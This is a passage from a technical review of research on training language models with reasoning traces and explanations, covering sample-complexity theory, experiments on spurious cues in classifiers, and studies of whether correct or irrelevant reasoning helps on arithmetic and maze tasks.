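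### Does longer reasoning take more examples?

A trace with a thousand steps has many more places to go wrong than a trace with ten, so longer reasoning might seem to need more training data. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with traces it need not. They study generators that apply the same next-token rule T times and treat the last token as the answer. For a set of such rules with finite VC dimension d, a sufficient number of examples is

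m = (c/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c depends on the set of rules but not on T. The VC dimension is a measure of how flexible a set of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers.

Without traces, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T, but no faster. Hanneke and colleagues showed that practically every growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some set of rules. Traces therefore save a lot of data for some kinds of long reasoning and very little for others.

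One of their constructions shows why the number of examples needed without traces can grow linearly with the number of steps, T. Each generator has a hidden string of bits. If the prompt is the beginning of that string, the generator outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose the hidden string starts with T zeros, and the prompts are one zero, two zeros, and so on up to T zeros. After T steps, each prompt leads to a different bit of the hidden string, so the answer to one prompt gives no information about the others, and a learner without traces has to see all T answers. A learner with traces needs only the longest prompt, because its trace contains the next T bits of the hidden string, which are exactly those answers.

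The constant c in the formula can be very large. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reduces the number of examples to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε for binary tokens, which is the best possible. The method trains several generators on random resamples of the data and combines their votes on each token. For a trace of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, it uses 16 generators. A single generator that fits all the training traces can still need a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of T. This result is probably more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, which produces one model. Logarithmic growth is slow, though: going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log T, whereas linear growth would multiply the number of examples by 100.

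These results assume that each prompt has one correct trace. Language models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so a trace shows only one of the possible continuations. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, found that with random steps, the number of traces needed is no longer independent of length in general. To predict the final token to within an error of ε after M random steps, it is enough to learn each step to within ε/M, and for some sets of rules the number of traces needed grows in proportion to M. These sets are worst cases built for particular lengths and accuracies, so they don't show that natural tasks behave this way.

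Traces kept a clear advantage in the more natural case, in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last d bits through a logistic formula. For reasoning of d² steps, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d with traces and to d² without them. A computationally efficient algorithm can also learn these generators from full traces, but none can learn them from final answers alone if a standard assumption in cryptography is true.

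### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee that traces do no harm holds only if H contains a rule that produces both the right answers and the training traces. Altabaa and colleagues (2025) give an example where it fails. Suppose some rule in H gets every answer right, but no rule in H ever reproduces a training trace. Every rule then has a trace error of 100%, including the one with perfect answers, so a learner that minimises trace error has no basis for choosing among them and may pick one whose answers are always wrong. A learner trained on the answers alone would still have the usual guarantee.

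For cases like this, they define a different measure. They take every rule whose output error exceeds the lowest achievable output error by at least ε, and calculate how far its trace error exceeds the lowest achievable trace error. The smallest such gap determines how much data the learner needs, and in the example it is zero.

Fine-tuning is less brittle than this example, which counts a trace as entirely wrong if any part of it differs. The fine-tuning loss scores each token separately, so the answer tokens still have some influence when the model can't reproduce the reasoning, though that influence can be small when the rationale is long. Traces written by someone who already knew the answer may have a mild version of this problem, because their wording depends on information the student won't have. That would fit the drop in Qwen3-8B's maths scores after training on such traces.

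*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) states the guarantee of near-independence from length for traces that all come from one fixed generator. Datasets such as e-SNLI don't meet this condition because many crowd workers wrote them. Two workers may give different correct reasons for the same label, and a rule that reproduces one worker's reasons will not match the other's.

The formula is also useless as a practical estimate for a large network. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a separate rule, the formula gives a requirement of about 112 billion training examples, even if we generously assume that bad rules match only half the time. In practice, fine-tuning works with thousands of examples, presumably because pretraining has already made most of those settings irrelevant.

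Another result in the appendix of *CoT Information* suggests how that could work. Suppose the learner begins with a probability for each rule and always picks the most probable one that fits the data. Then ln(1/p) replaces ln|H| in the formula, where p is the starting probability of the true rule. If p is 1 in 1,000, the worked example gives the same 15 traces however many rules there are. With answer-only training, the learner will still pick the username rule if it starts out more probable than the insult rule, and more posts of the same kind won't change that.

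In practice, training adjusts weights to lower an average loss rather than searching for a rule that fits everything, so it may stop at an easily reached rule that fits most of the data. BERT, for example, learned to rely on word overlap even though some of its training pairs contradicted that rule. Similarly, a model trained on targets that include reasoning traces can reach a low loss by predicting the traces' wording well, while its answers still depend on a cue.

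The proof works with any trace, even one that isn't a sensible argument, as long as the true rule and the bad rules would produce different versions of it. Altabaa and colleagues compare a trace to a codeword, and suggest designing traces so that different rules are as easy as possible to tell apart. The proof is therefore consistent with the finding that incorrect reasoning sometimes helps in training. The theorem's guarantee covers only the answers, so it can't show that a model has understood the reasons it learned to write.

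## Do explanations make classifiers rely less on misleading cues?

The statistical argument for reasoning traces assumes that a model's stated reasons affect its answers, and only experiments can show how often they do. The two main studies of classifiers disagree. Ross and colleagues (2022) found that training on explanations tended to make models rely less on misleading cues when training data was scarce, but often made them rely on those cues more when data was plentiful. Ludan and colleagues (2023) found that explanations greatly reduced GPT-3's reliance on such cues, and that the benefit grew with more data.

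### Planting a cue that matches every label

Ludan and colleagues used four tasks with two possible answers each, from datasets that include human explanations. The datasets were e-SNLI, CREAK (judging whether a factual claim is true), ComVE (picking the more sensible of two sentences) and SBIC (deciding whether a social media post is offensive).

For each cue they built a training set like the one with usernames: 500 positive examples with the cue and 500 negative ones without it. They used four cues on every task:

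- The input is longer than the median.
- Its first verb is in the present tense.
- Its first noun is plural.
- It falls into one of two clusters that a program made by grouping similar inputs. A person reading the examples would be unlikely to notice this one.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of these sets twice, once on answers alone and once on an explanation followed by the answer. They also trained both kinds of model on 1,000 ordinary examples, which had no artificial link between the cue and the label. They then tested every model on 500 ordinary examples.

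The first of their two measures is the accuracy drop:

drop = accuracy after ordinary training − accuracy after training with the cue

When GPT-3 was trained on answers alone, adding the plural-noun cue to its training data lowered its e-SNLI score from 91.6% to 69.0%, a drop of 22.6 points. When it was trained with explanations, the cue lowered its score by only 3.8 points, from 89.2% to 85.4%.

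The other measure is the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue (the Matthews correlation coefficient), which runs from −1 to 1. If half the inputs have the cue and the model gives each answer half the time, it equals the rate of positive answers on inputs with the cue minus the rate on inputs without it. In that case, the answer-only model's correlation of 0.578 with plural nouns would mean that it answered "true" for about 79% of the inputs that began with a plural noun and 21% of the rest. Explanations lowered the correlation to 0.221, which would mean about 61% and 39%.

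The table gives the results for the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the four cues. In each cell, the first number is for answer-only training and the second is for training with explanations.

| Task | Accuracy drop (points) | Accuracy after training with the cue (%) | Correlation with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 20.3 / 4.9 | 71.4 / 84.4 | 0.494 / 0.179 |
| CREAK | 15.1 / 6.0 | 69.1 / 79.1 | 0.540 / 0.232 |
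| SBIC | 11.2 / 4.7 | 67.9 / 70.4 | 0.363 / 0.161 |
| ComVE | 5.1 / 3.9 | 91.9 / 91.7 | 0.140 / 0.095 |

The average correlation across the four tasks fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Explanations helped most where the answer-only model had relied heavily on the cue. On ComVE, that model had hardly used the cues, so there was little reliance to reduce.

Training with explanations worked without anyone having to know what the cue was, which is an advantage over adding counterexamples. With the cluster cue on e-SNLI, the answer-only model scored 70.6%, while the model trained with explanations scored 89.2%, as high as after ordinary training. GPT-3 could also write the explanations itself, given ten human examples and the right answers. Its explanations raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

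Explanations helped much less with some cues. When usernames marked the offensive posts in SBIC, the correlation between GPT-3's predictions and the "@" sign was 0.991 after answer-only training and 0.915 after training with explanations. Accuracy was worse than guessing in both cases (42.6% and 38.3%). Although explanations corrected GPT-3's mistake about the Planet of the Apes post, they barely reduced its reliance on usernames overall. By contrast, when the cue was a word for a woman or girl in an e-SNLI premise, explanations cut the correlation from 0.684 to 0.080 and raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that usernames were harder to overcome because the model only has to spot a single token. If they are right, explanations may be least effective against the simplest shortcuts.

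The averages are also less exact than they look, because the paper reports some results inconsistently. For SBIC with the length cue, it gives the correlation after training with explanations as 0.670 in one place and 0.166 in another, and the average uses the lower figure. With the higher one, the overall correlation after training with explanations would be about 0.20 instead of 0.167. One e-SNLI condition also appears twice with accuracies about nine points apart, although the model trained with explanations leads by more than 18 points both times. Such inconsistencies are too small to explain the effects on CREAK and e-SNLI, but differences of a point or two between conditions may mean very little.

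### What explanations cost, and when they pay off

When the training data had no planted cue, explanations lowered the largest model's accuracy by an average of 1.75 points. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, lost 13.2 points. Its score on ComVE fell from 79.2% to 52.4%, barely above chance. Ludan and colleagues think small models write poor explanations, which lead them to wrong answers.

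With a planted cue, explanations improved the smallest model by only 1.8 points on average, and its predictions remained strongly correlated with the cue (0.606, down from 0.728). The benefit didn't grow steadily with model size. Averaging the per-task results gives a gain of about 8.4 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 6.3 for the 175-billion-parameter model, which had less to gain because it relied less on the cues even without explanations.

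Both measures can mislead when a still smaller model can't do the task, because a model that performs badly even without a cue has little accuracy to lose, and random answers aren't correlated with the cues. T5-base, with 220 million parameters, looked more robust on e-SNLI after training with explanations. Its average drop shrank from 18.5 to 10.5 points, and its correlation with the cues fell from 0.505 to 0.248. But its accuracy after training with a cue was only 45.2% with explanations, compared with 68.2% with answers only.

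In most real datasets, a misleading cue matches the label only some of the time. Ludan and colleagues therefore varied the cluster cue's strength, meaning its correlation with the label in the training data, on e-SNLI. If half the examples have the cue and the two labels are equally common, a strength of 0.8 means that the cue matches the label 90% of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for answer-only training and then for training with explanations.

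| Cue strength | Share of examples the cue matches | 1,000 training examples | 4,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 91.4 / 86.8 | 94.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 85.8 / 82.8 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84.2 / 87.0 | 88.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81.0 / 86.8 | 83.2 / 91.0 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61.4 / 79.8 | 58.8 / 87.6 |

The paper reports that explanations improve accuracy when the cue's strength is above about 0.8. In its table, explanations are already slightly ahead at 0.8 and behind or level at 0.6, so the break-even point probably lies between the two. Below that point, the cue does limited damage, and learning to write explanations lowers accuracy more than protection from the cue raises it. The curve comes from one task and one cue, so the threshold could easily be different for others.

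Extra data helped the models trained with explanations most when the cue was perfect. Their lead over the answer-only models grew from 18.4 points with 1,000 examples to 28.8 with 4,000, because they improved while the answer-only models got slightly worse. Explanations also gained ground on SBIC and ComVE with the tense and length cues, going from about a point behind on average to 8.4 points ahead. But the researchers also changed the training schedule. To save money, they went through the 4,000 examples once at a higher learning rate, whereas they had gone through the 1,000 examples four times.

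### Testing for cues that were already there

Ross and colleagues trained T5, BART and GPT-2 models without planting any cues. They used two sizes of each model, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. For natural language inference, they trained on 1,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset for which e-SNLI provides explanations. For commonsense reasoning, they trained on up to 7,598 questions from CommonsenseQA. They repeated each comparison with five random seeds for inference and ten for commonsense, training more than 700 models in all.

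With no planted cue to track, they needed test questions on which the cues in the training data would give wrong answers. They used several kinds:

- HANS, the set of sentence pairs on which word overlap misleads.
- CAD, a set of inference examples that people edited so that the right label changes. Someone might change "There are children present" to "There are no children present", for instance. A model that bases its answer on the unchanged words will get one version wrong.
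- "Hard" subsets of the ordinary SNLI and CommonsenseQA tests, on which the usual cues point to the wrong answer.
- SNLI test pairs that an earlier classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis.

To build the hard subsets, the researchers looked for features that were correlated with a label in the training data more strongly than expected by chance. SNLI had 3,496 of them. For example, the words "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" are correlated with contradiction, and "outdoors" and heavy word overlap with entailment. A test item is "easy" if its cues point to the right label and "hard" if they point to a wrong one. The researchers left out items whose cues disagreed. A model that relies on cues should do much better on the easy items than on the hard ones, so a smaller gap suggests less reliance. For the inference task, this left only 76 easy items and 333 hard ones, so the gap is a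 noisy measure.

With little training data, explanations generally made the BART and GPT-2 inference models more robust, but the gains were small. After training on 1,000 examples, BART-large scored 73.8% on the hard subset with answers alone and about two points more with explanations (standard error 0.9). Explanations also raised its score by 1.75 points on CAD and 0.4 on HANS. With more data, every model except BART-large did worse with explanations than with answers alone on at least some of the tests based on SNLI's own test set, and BART-base also did worse on HANS.

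The T5 models didn't fit this pattern. Explanations lowered their HANS scores at every amount of data, but with 5,000 examples or more, explanations also narrowed T5-large's gap between easy and hard items. On CommonsenseQA, explanations generally helped the larger BART and GPT-2 models, and tended to hurt the smaller ones and both T5 models when they trained on the full dataset. Most gains on hard questions were no bigger than the standard error. CommonsenseQA had only 43 features significantly correlated with the answer, so there may have been few shortcuts for explanations to prevent.

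The tests often gave conflicting results for the same model. Across all the inference experiments, the changes in HANS and CAD scores had a correlation of only 0.27. HANS was also a poor test of the models trained on 1,000 examples. Four of these models, for which the paper gives exact scores, got between 50% and 53% when trained on answers alone, close to the 50% that a model would get by always predicting entailment. They could barely tell entailment from non-entailment, so explanations could hardly make them worse at it.

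The kind of explanation mattered too. When Ross and colleagues trained BART-large on 1,000 CommonsenseQA examples, explanations of why the right option is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it by 4.1. The difference remained when they cut both kinds to the same maximum length. Both research teams also trained models on explanations shuffled between examples, which kept some of the benefit for GPT-3 but mostly hurt the smaller models.

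### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree that larger models tend to get more out of explanations. Otherwise their designs differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | GPT-3 study (2023) | Study of smaller models (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the target | Explanation, then label | Label, then explanation, mixed with answer-only copies |
| Cues | One planted cue, usually perfect | Many imperfect cues already in the data |
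| Model size | Main results from 175 billion parameters | 140 to 774 million parameters |
| Training examples | 1,000, sometimes 4,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Test | Ordinary examples, where the planted cue is uninformative | Examples on which common cues mislead |

The strength of the cues probably best explains these results. In the GPT-3 experiments, explanations lowered accuracy when the cue was weak, even though the model was very large. No single word in SNLI comes close to predicting the label every time, so its cues may have been weak enough that explanations hurt the smaller models more than they helped. This would fit the harm Ross and colleagues found with plentiful data. It doesn't explain why explanations helped when data was scarce, but in that setting they also raised BART-large's ordinary test score by a point, so they may just have helped it learn the task.

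Cue strength could also explain why extra data had opposite effects. If a cue matches every label, another 3,000 examples contain no exceptions and only reinforce the answer-only model's reliance on it. If the cue is imperfect, more data brings more exceptions, which a model trained on answers alone can gradually learn from, so explanations would add less. The GPT-3 results are roughly consistent with this. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples increased the advantage of explanations by 10 points when the cue was perfect, but reduced it slightly at a strength of 0.8. But at 0.6, more data helped the explanation-trained model catch up, which we wouldn't expect from this account.

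The order of the explanation and the label might matter just as much. GPT-3 gave its explanation first, so the explanation could affect its choice of label. The smaller models gave the label first, so their explanations may have done less to reduce their reliance on a cue.

Putting the explanation first wouldn't necessarily have helped the smaller models. Both teams trained BART-base on 1,000 examples from e-SNLI without a planted cue. On a two-answer version of the task, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 46.2% with the explanation first. On the three-answer version, adding explanations after the label raised accuracy by 0.2 points, from 75.4% with answers alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the models also trained for different lengths of time and only the label-first model had answer-only copies in its data. But Wadhwa and colleagues also found that small models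 were more accurate with the label first.

Neither of the two main studies compared the two orders while keeping everything else the same, and neither tested natural cues in a very large model. An experiment that tested each order with both weak and strong cues, at several model sizes, could settle much of the disagreement.

### Newer models and longer traces

Later experiments have used larger open models and longer traces, but none has repeated either design exactly. The most informative comparison is in Gui and Ji's *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025). They studied a shortcut, learned mostly in pretraining, of judging a conclusion by whether it sounds plausible instead of whether it follows from the premises.

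Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on yes-or-no questions from two datasets, PrOntoQA for logical deduction and CLadder for cause and effect. The training questions described familiar events. The test also included questions in which the researchers had changed or swapped the events to make the story implausible. The logic still determined the answer, but knowledge of what usually happens no longer helped.

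The researchers compared answer-only targets with targets that put a reasoning trace before the answer. They also tried a more direct remedy, causality-aware post-training, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three human examples, finds the events in a training question and its trace and replaces them with symbols. "Husbands set the alarm", for instance, becomes "{symbol_1} = 1".
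2. A program replaces each symbol with a random capital letter, so that no letter is regularly associated with an answer.
3. The model trains on the converted question and its target.
4. Test questions go through the same conversion before the model sees them.

The table shows accuracy in percent after training on 90% of each dataset.

| Training | PrOntoQA, familiar | PrOntoQA, implausible | CLadder, familiar | CLadder, implausible |
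|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 100.0 | 58.0 | 90.3 | 86.5 |
| Trace and answer | 100.0 | 74.0 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Symbols, answer-only | 99.3 | 91.5 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| Symbols, trace and answer | 99.5 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 94.6 |

On PrOntoQA, both ordinary methods, answer-only training and training with traces, gave perfect scores on familiar questions. On implausible questions, the model trained only on answers did only slightly better than guessing. Traces partly compensated for the misleading event names, adding 16 points, but the model still got about a quarter of these questions wrong. Replacing the names with letters fixed most of the problem, and traces then added only 1.5 points. With just 100 training examples, traces slightly lowered accuracy on the converted questions.

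The results on CLadder were different. Traces raised accuracy on implausible questions by about nine points, and also converting the events lowered it slightly. But traces also added five points on familiar questions, and the answer-only model lost fewer than four points when events became implausible. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better causal calculations, and a smaller part from resisting a shortcut.

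Gui and Ji give a reason why traces can't be a complete fix. Suppose a question contains a logical structure S and a set of events E, and the right answer Y depends only on S. If the trace captured S perfectly and the model chose Y from the trace alone, E could have no influence. But a language model can still read the original question while it writes the answer, so E can affect Y directly. Replacing the events with random letters removes that information, but the developer must already know that event names are irrelevant. Explanations can also help with cues that nobody has noticed.

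These results also show that reasoning doesn't always become harmful as data grows. On PrOntoQA's implausible questions, the advantage of traces was about 9 points with 100 training examples and 16 after training on most of the dataset. Ross and colleagues found the opposite on SNLI. But Qwen2.5-3B was larger than any of their models, wrote its reasoning before the answer, and worked on problems that need several steps, so we can't tell which of these differences was responsible.

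Training on explanations can still lower accuracy on tasks that need little reasoning, even with larger models. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, using 20,000 examples of each, with rationales from GPT-3.5 placed before the answers. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, mostly easier ones such as classification. Accuracy still fell on some tasks when the researchers used a 13-billion-parameter model or had stronger models write the rationales. They didn't measure reliance on misleading cues, so explanations may have made some of these classifiers more robust while lowering their ordinary scores. A developer would still need a good reason to accept that loss, such as evidence of a strong misleading cue in the data.

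The broadest test on unfamiliar data can't show whether explanations helped, because it had no answer-only models for comparison. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned about 700 versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label and then an explanation, and tested them on 19 datasets unlike the training data. An OLMo model trained on 128 e-SNLI examples per label scored above 80 on e-SNLI's own test but averaged 55.7 across the new datasets. (The scores are macro F1, which gives every label equal weight.) On HANS, which tests whether models are misled by word overlap, four of the leading configurations scored between 43 and 66, so models that explain their answers can still fail on this cue.

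Answer-only training still makes newer models rely heavily on shortcuts. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA questions in which the right option always had "(Reward: 5)" beside it and the wrong ones had "(Reward: 0)". When they moved the 5 to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option on 97 to 100% of questions. Without the annotations, the same models answered between 72 and 78% of questions correctly on average, so they had kept most of their ability to answer the questions but didn't use it when the cue was there. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" in training had the same effect.

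Jia and Wu also varied how often the cue was right, using multiple-choice maths problems. Reliance on the cue reached about half its full extent when the cue marked the right option in 86 to 94% of training examples, depending on the model. This is close to the 90% match at which explanations started to help GPT-3 on e-SNLI, but the two tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly. Even a few examples with the cue had a noticeable effect. In one run with Gemma, where the cue appeared in only about 1% of the training data (roughly 60 examples), accuracy with the cue on a wrong option was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a separate model trained without the cue.

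Asking for reasoning after the model had learned the shortcut helped little. When Jia and Wu told Gemma to work step by step at test time, it still followed the misplaced annotation on 89 to 93% of questions. In a separate test, they explicitly told Gemma to ignore the annotation, and it still followed it every time. They didn't train any models on reasoning traces, so their experiments don't show whether including traces in the training targets would have prevented the shortcut from forming.

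## Does it matter whether the reasoning is correct?

If explanations work by teaching a model what makes an answer right, explanations that have nothing to do with the question shouldn't help. Researchers test this by keeping the questions and answers the same while swapping the reasoning between examples, scrambling it or adding errors to it. A swapped explanation has the usual length, style and vocabulary, so if it still helps, the benefit must come from something other than its reasons. The results differ a lot between tasks. Irrelevant reasoning was worse than none on arithmetic problems, but in some maze experiments it worked better than correct reasoning.

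### Explanations from the wrong example

Ludan and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on CREAK (judging factual claims) and e-SNLI, the tasks on which explanations had helped it most. They replaced each training explanation with one from another example that had the same label, so a true claim about the Liberty Bell could come with an explanation of why some other claim is true. When the training data contained a planted cue, the original explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points over training on answers alone, and the mismatched ones raised it by 2.85. Nearly three quarters of the benefit therefore depended on the explanation fitting the input.

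Mismatched explanations raised accuracy by 4.5 points on CREAK and 1.2 on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI figure is uncertain because the paper gives two different answer-only accuracies for the condition it is based on. Using the other accuracy, the gain would also be about 4.5 points.

The average correlation between GPT-3's predictions and the cue on CREAK makes mismatched explanations look better than they are. It was 0.116 with mismatched explanations and 0.253 with proper ones, but the lower figure averages correlations of 0.457, 0.319 and −0.427, which partly cancel out. A negative correlation shows as much dependence on the cue as a positive one of the same size. Ignoring the signs gives an average of 0.401, between the figures for proper explanations and answer-only training (0.572).

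Ludan and colleagues suggest that a mismatched explanation helps because it distracts the model from the cue, but they didn't test this. The distraction could work as regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Much of the loss comes from the explanation, so training does less to perfect the model's label predictions. This can help when a cue matches every label.

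The mismatched explanations may also have carried some information. They came from examples with the same label, so if people word explanations of true claims differently from explanations of false ones, GPT-3 could have learned to write the right kind of explanation for each label. Training on filler text of the same length would help distinguish these accounts, because filler could distract the model but would contain no information about the label.

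Ross and colleagues found that their smaller models did worse on most tests when trained with rationales shuffled between examples than with no rationales. Small models may have less capacity to spare for learning text that the input doesn't predict. By contrast, the word-shuffled rationales that barely affected Wadhwa and colleagues' label-first models still contained words relevant to the question, so relevant content may matter more to a model than readable sentences.

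### Arithmetic that a program can check

A classifier often has to make only one judgement, so it may not need its explanation. Problems with many steps are a better test, provided that someone can tell whether the steps are right. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems along with complete solutions. One of its problems gives four facts, which amount to the following:

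- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

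1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The walruses are irrelevant. The problem doesn't mention the totals in steps 4 and 5, so the solver has to work out that it needs them.

A checking program accepts a trace if it is readable, defines every quantity before using it, does the arithmetic correctly, and ends with the quantity in the question. Each step must also use exactly the quantities the problem requires. If step 4 added the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, the checker would reject the trace, even though both numbers are 21. The checker's one gap is that it doesn't test how a step combines its quantities, so it can accept a trace that multiplies the number of crocodiles by the number of bones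 in a lizard.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a separate 124-million-parameter model from scratch on each kind of trace. Each model was trained on about 51 million problems that needed at most 15 operations, then tested on problems that needed up to 23. Guessing at random would get about 4% right. Always answering zero would get about 15%, because one zero in a chain of multiplications makes every later result zero.

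### Irrelevant steps and scrambled steps

For the "swapped" traces, each problem came with the solution to a different problem. For the scrambled ones, the researchers shuffled the tokens in the first part of the correct trace and left the rest intact. The table shows accuracy in percent by the number of operations a problem needs.

| Training traces | 4 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
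| Correct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 98.6 | 96.2 | 78.0 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All scrambled | 89.5 | 53.0 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 100.0 | 82.3 | 29.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 100.0 | 94.4 | 48.9 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

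Across all problems of up to 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces scored 82%. Nearly half of those problems needed four operations or fewer, which made a high score easier to get. The model trained with no traces scored 88%, so irrelevant traces were slightly worse than none. On problems with 20 operations, both models did little better than always answering zero, while the model trained on correct traces scored 83%.

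When training traces are unrelated to the questions, a model can't use the question to predict the trace, so it does best by learning a stock trace. Puduppully and colleagues give two example questions, one about bones in sharks and one about animals in an enclosure for newts. For both, the model wrote practically the same trace about canned peas and chicken wings, ended it at zero, and then gave the right answer (11 and 7). It must have worked out those answers directly from the questions, which it could do only when a question required a short chain of steps.

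Light scrambling did no measurable harm, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. The "10%" condition affected about 21% of the tokens, because the researchers always scrambled whole sentences. Heavier scrambling did much more damage, but the model trained on traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled still scored 43.5% on problems with 20 operations, compared with 18.0% for the model trained without traces.

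Scrambled traces can help because they still contain names and numbers from the problem. In one example, a model wrote a jumble of tokens and then two readable steps that used B = 13 and K = 22. It had never properly defined either symbol, but both values were correct for the quantities it needed. In another example, it used 5 where it needed 19, and the mistake carried through to its answer. The model seems to have done some of its calculation within the jumble and then read the results from it. This agrees with the theoretical result that a trace can be informative without being a sensible argument.

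### What correct traces do and don't teach

A model trained only on correct traces still produced invalid reasoning on some harder problems, even when its answers were right. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of its right answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long barely changed the last figure. Of the 750 invalid traces behind right answers at 23 operations, 366 had defects visible in the trace itself, such as an undefined symbol. The other 384 had defects that showed up only when the checker compared the trace with the problem, and nearly all used a wrong quantity.

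In most of those cases, the model reached the right answer by luck, because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one (234 cases) or the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero (119). iGSM has only 23 possible numbers and many zeros, so mistakes probably leave the answer correct more often than they would in most real tasks. The rise with difficulty is harder to dismiss, because the model was trained only on valid traces.

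Correct traces can also teach a shortcut. The training traces included only the calculations that the question required, and the model learned to do the same. The paper that introduced iGSM interpreted this as a sign of planning. But every training question asked about the end of the chain, the one quantity that nothing else depends on, so a model that just worked towards the end of the chain would write the same traces as one that calculated what the question needed.

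To distinguish between the two rules, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. On problems built with 20 operations, the share of right answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Of the unnecessary quantities the model added, 89% to 97% belonged to the chain for the original question, although that chain contained at most 28% of the unnecessary quantities it could have added. The model usually answered the new question without extra steps, so it hadn't learned only the cruder rule, but that rule still influenced it somewhat.

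Steps can also be correct but unnecessary. The researchers trained two models on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, even those the question didn't require. At 15 operations these models scored 86.5% and 90.1%, below the 98.8% for shorter traces. At 23 operations they scored 68.7% and 67.0%, while three runs with the shorter traces scored between 47% and 59%. Runs of the same recipe can differ by ten points at that level, so the longer traces' advantage is uncertain, but unnecessary steps clearly did far less harm than irrelevant ones.

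### Mazes, where irrelevant traces did better

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found almost the opposite. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and scores each one by the number of steps taken to reach it plus what its distance from the goal would be if there were no walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The log records each cell when A* adds it to the list and again when A* explores it.

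The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes without loops. They trained some models on correct logs, some on logs from other mazes, and some on only the final path. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
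| No loops, many short dead ends | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Swapped logs worked about as well as correct ones on mazes without loops, and only swapped logs led to real success on caves. The gap was larger when the researchers trained new models on mazes with randomly placed walls. Models trained on swapped logs then scored 95.4% on caves, compared with 62.1% for those trained on correct logs. They also scored higher on the kind of maze used in training, 89.1% to 56.2%, so their advantage wasn't limited to unfamiliar mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different random starting point and with a different shuffle of the logs, and swapped logs still gave better results.

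One reason may be that correct logs are hard to write. They often run to thousands of tokens, and a single mistake can make everything after it wrong. Across all the test mazes, the models trained on correct logs wrote output the checking program couldn't read in 31 to 36% of cases, compared with 4 to 10% for the models trained on swapped logs. Mistakes in the log will hurt the performance of a model that has learned to rely on it, but a model trained on swapped logs has nothing in its log to rely on.

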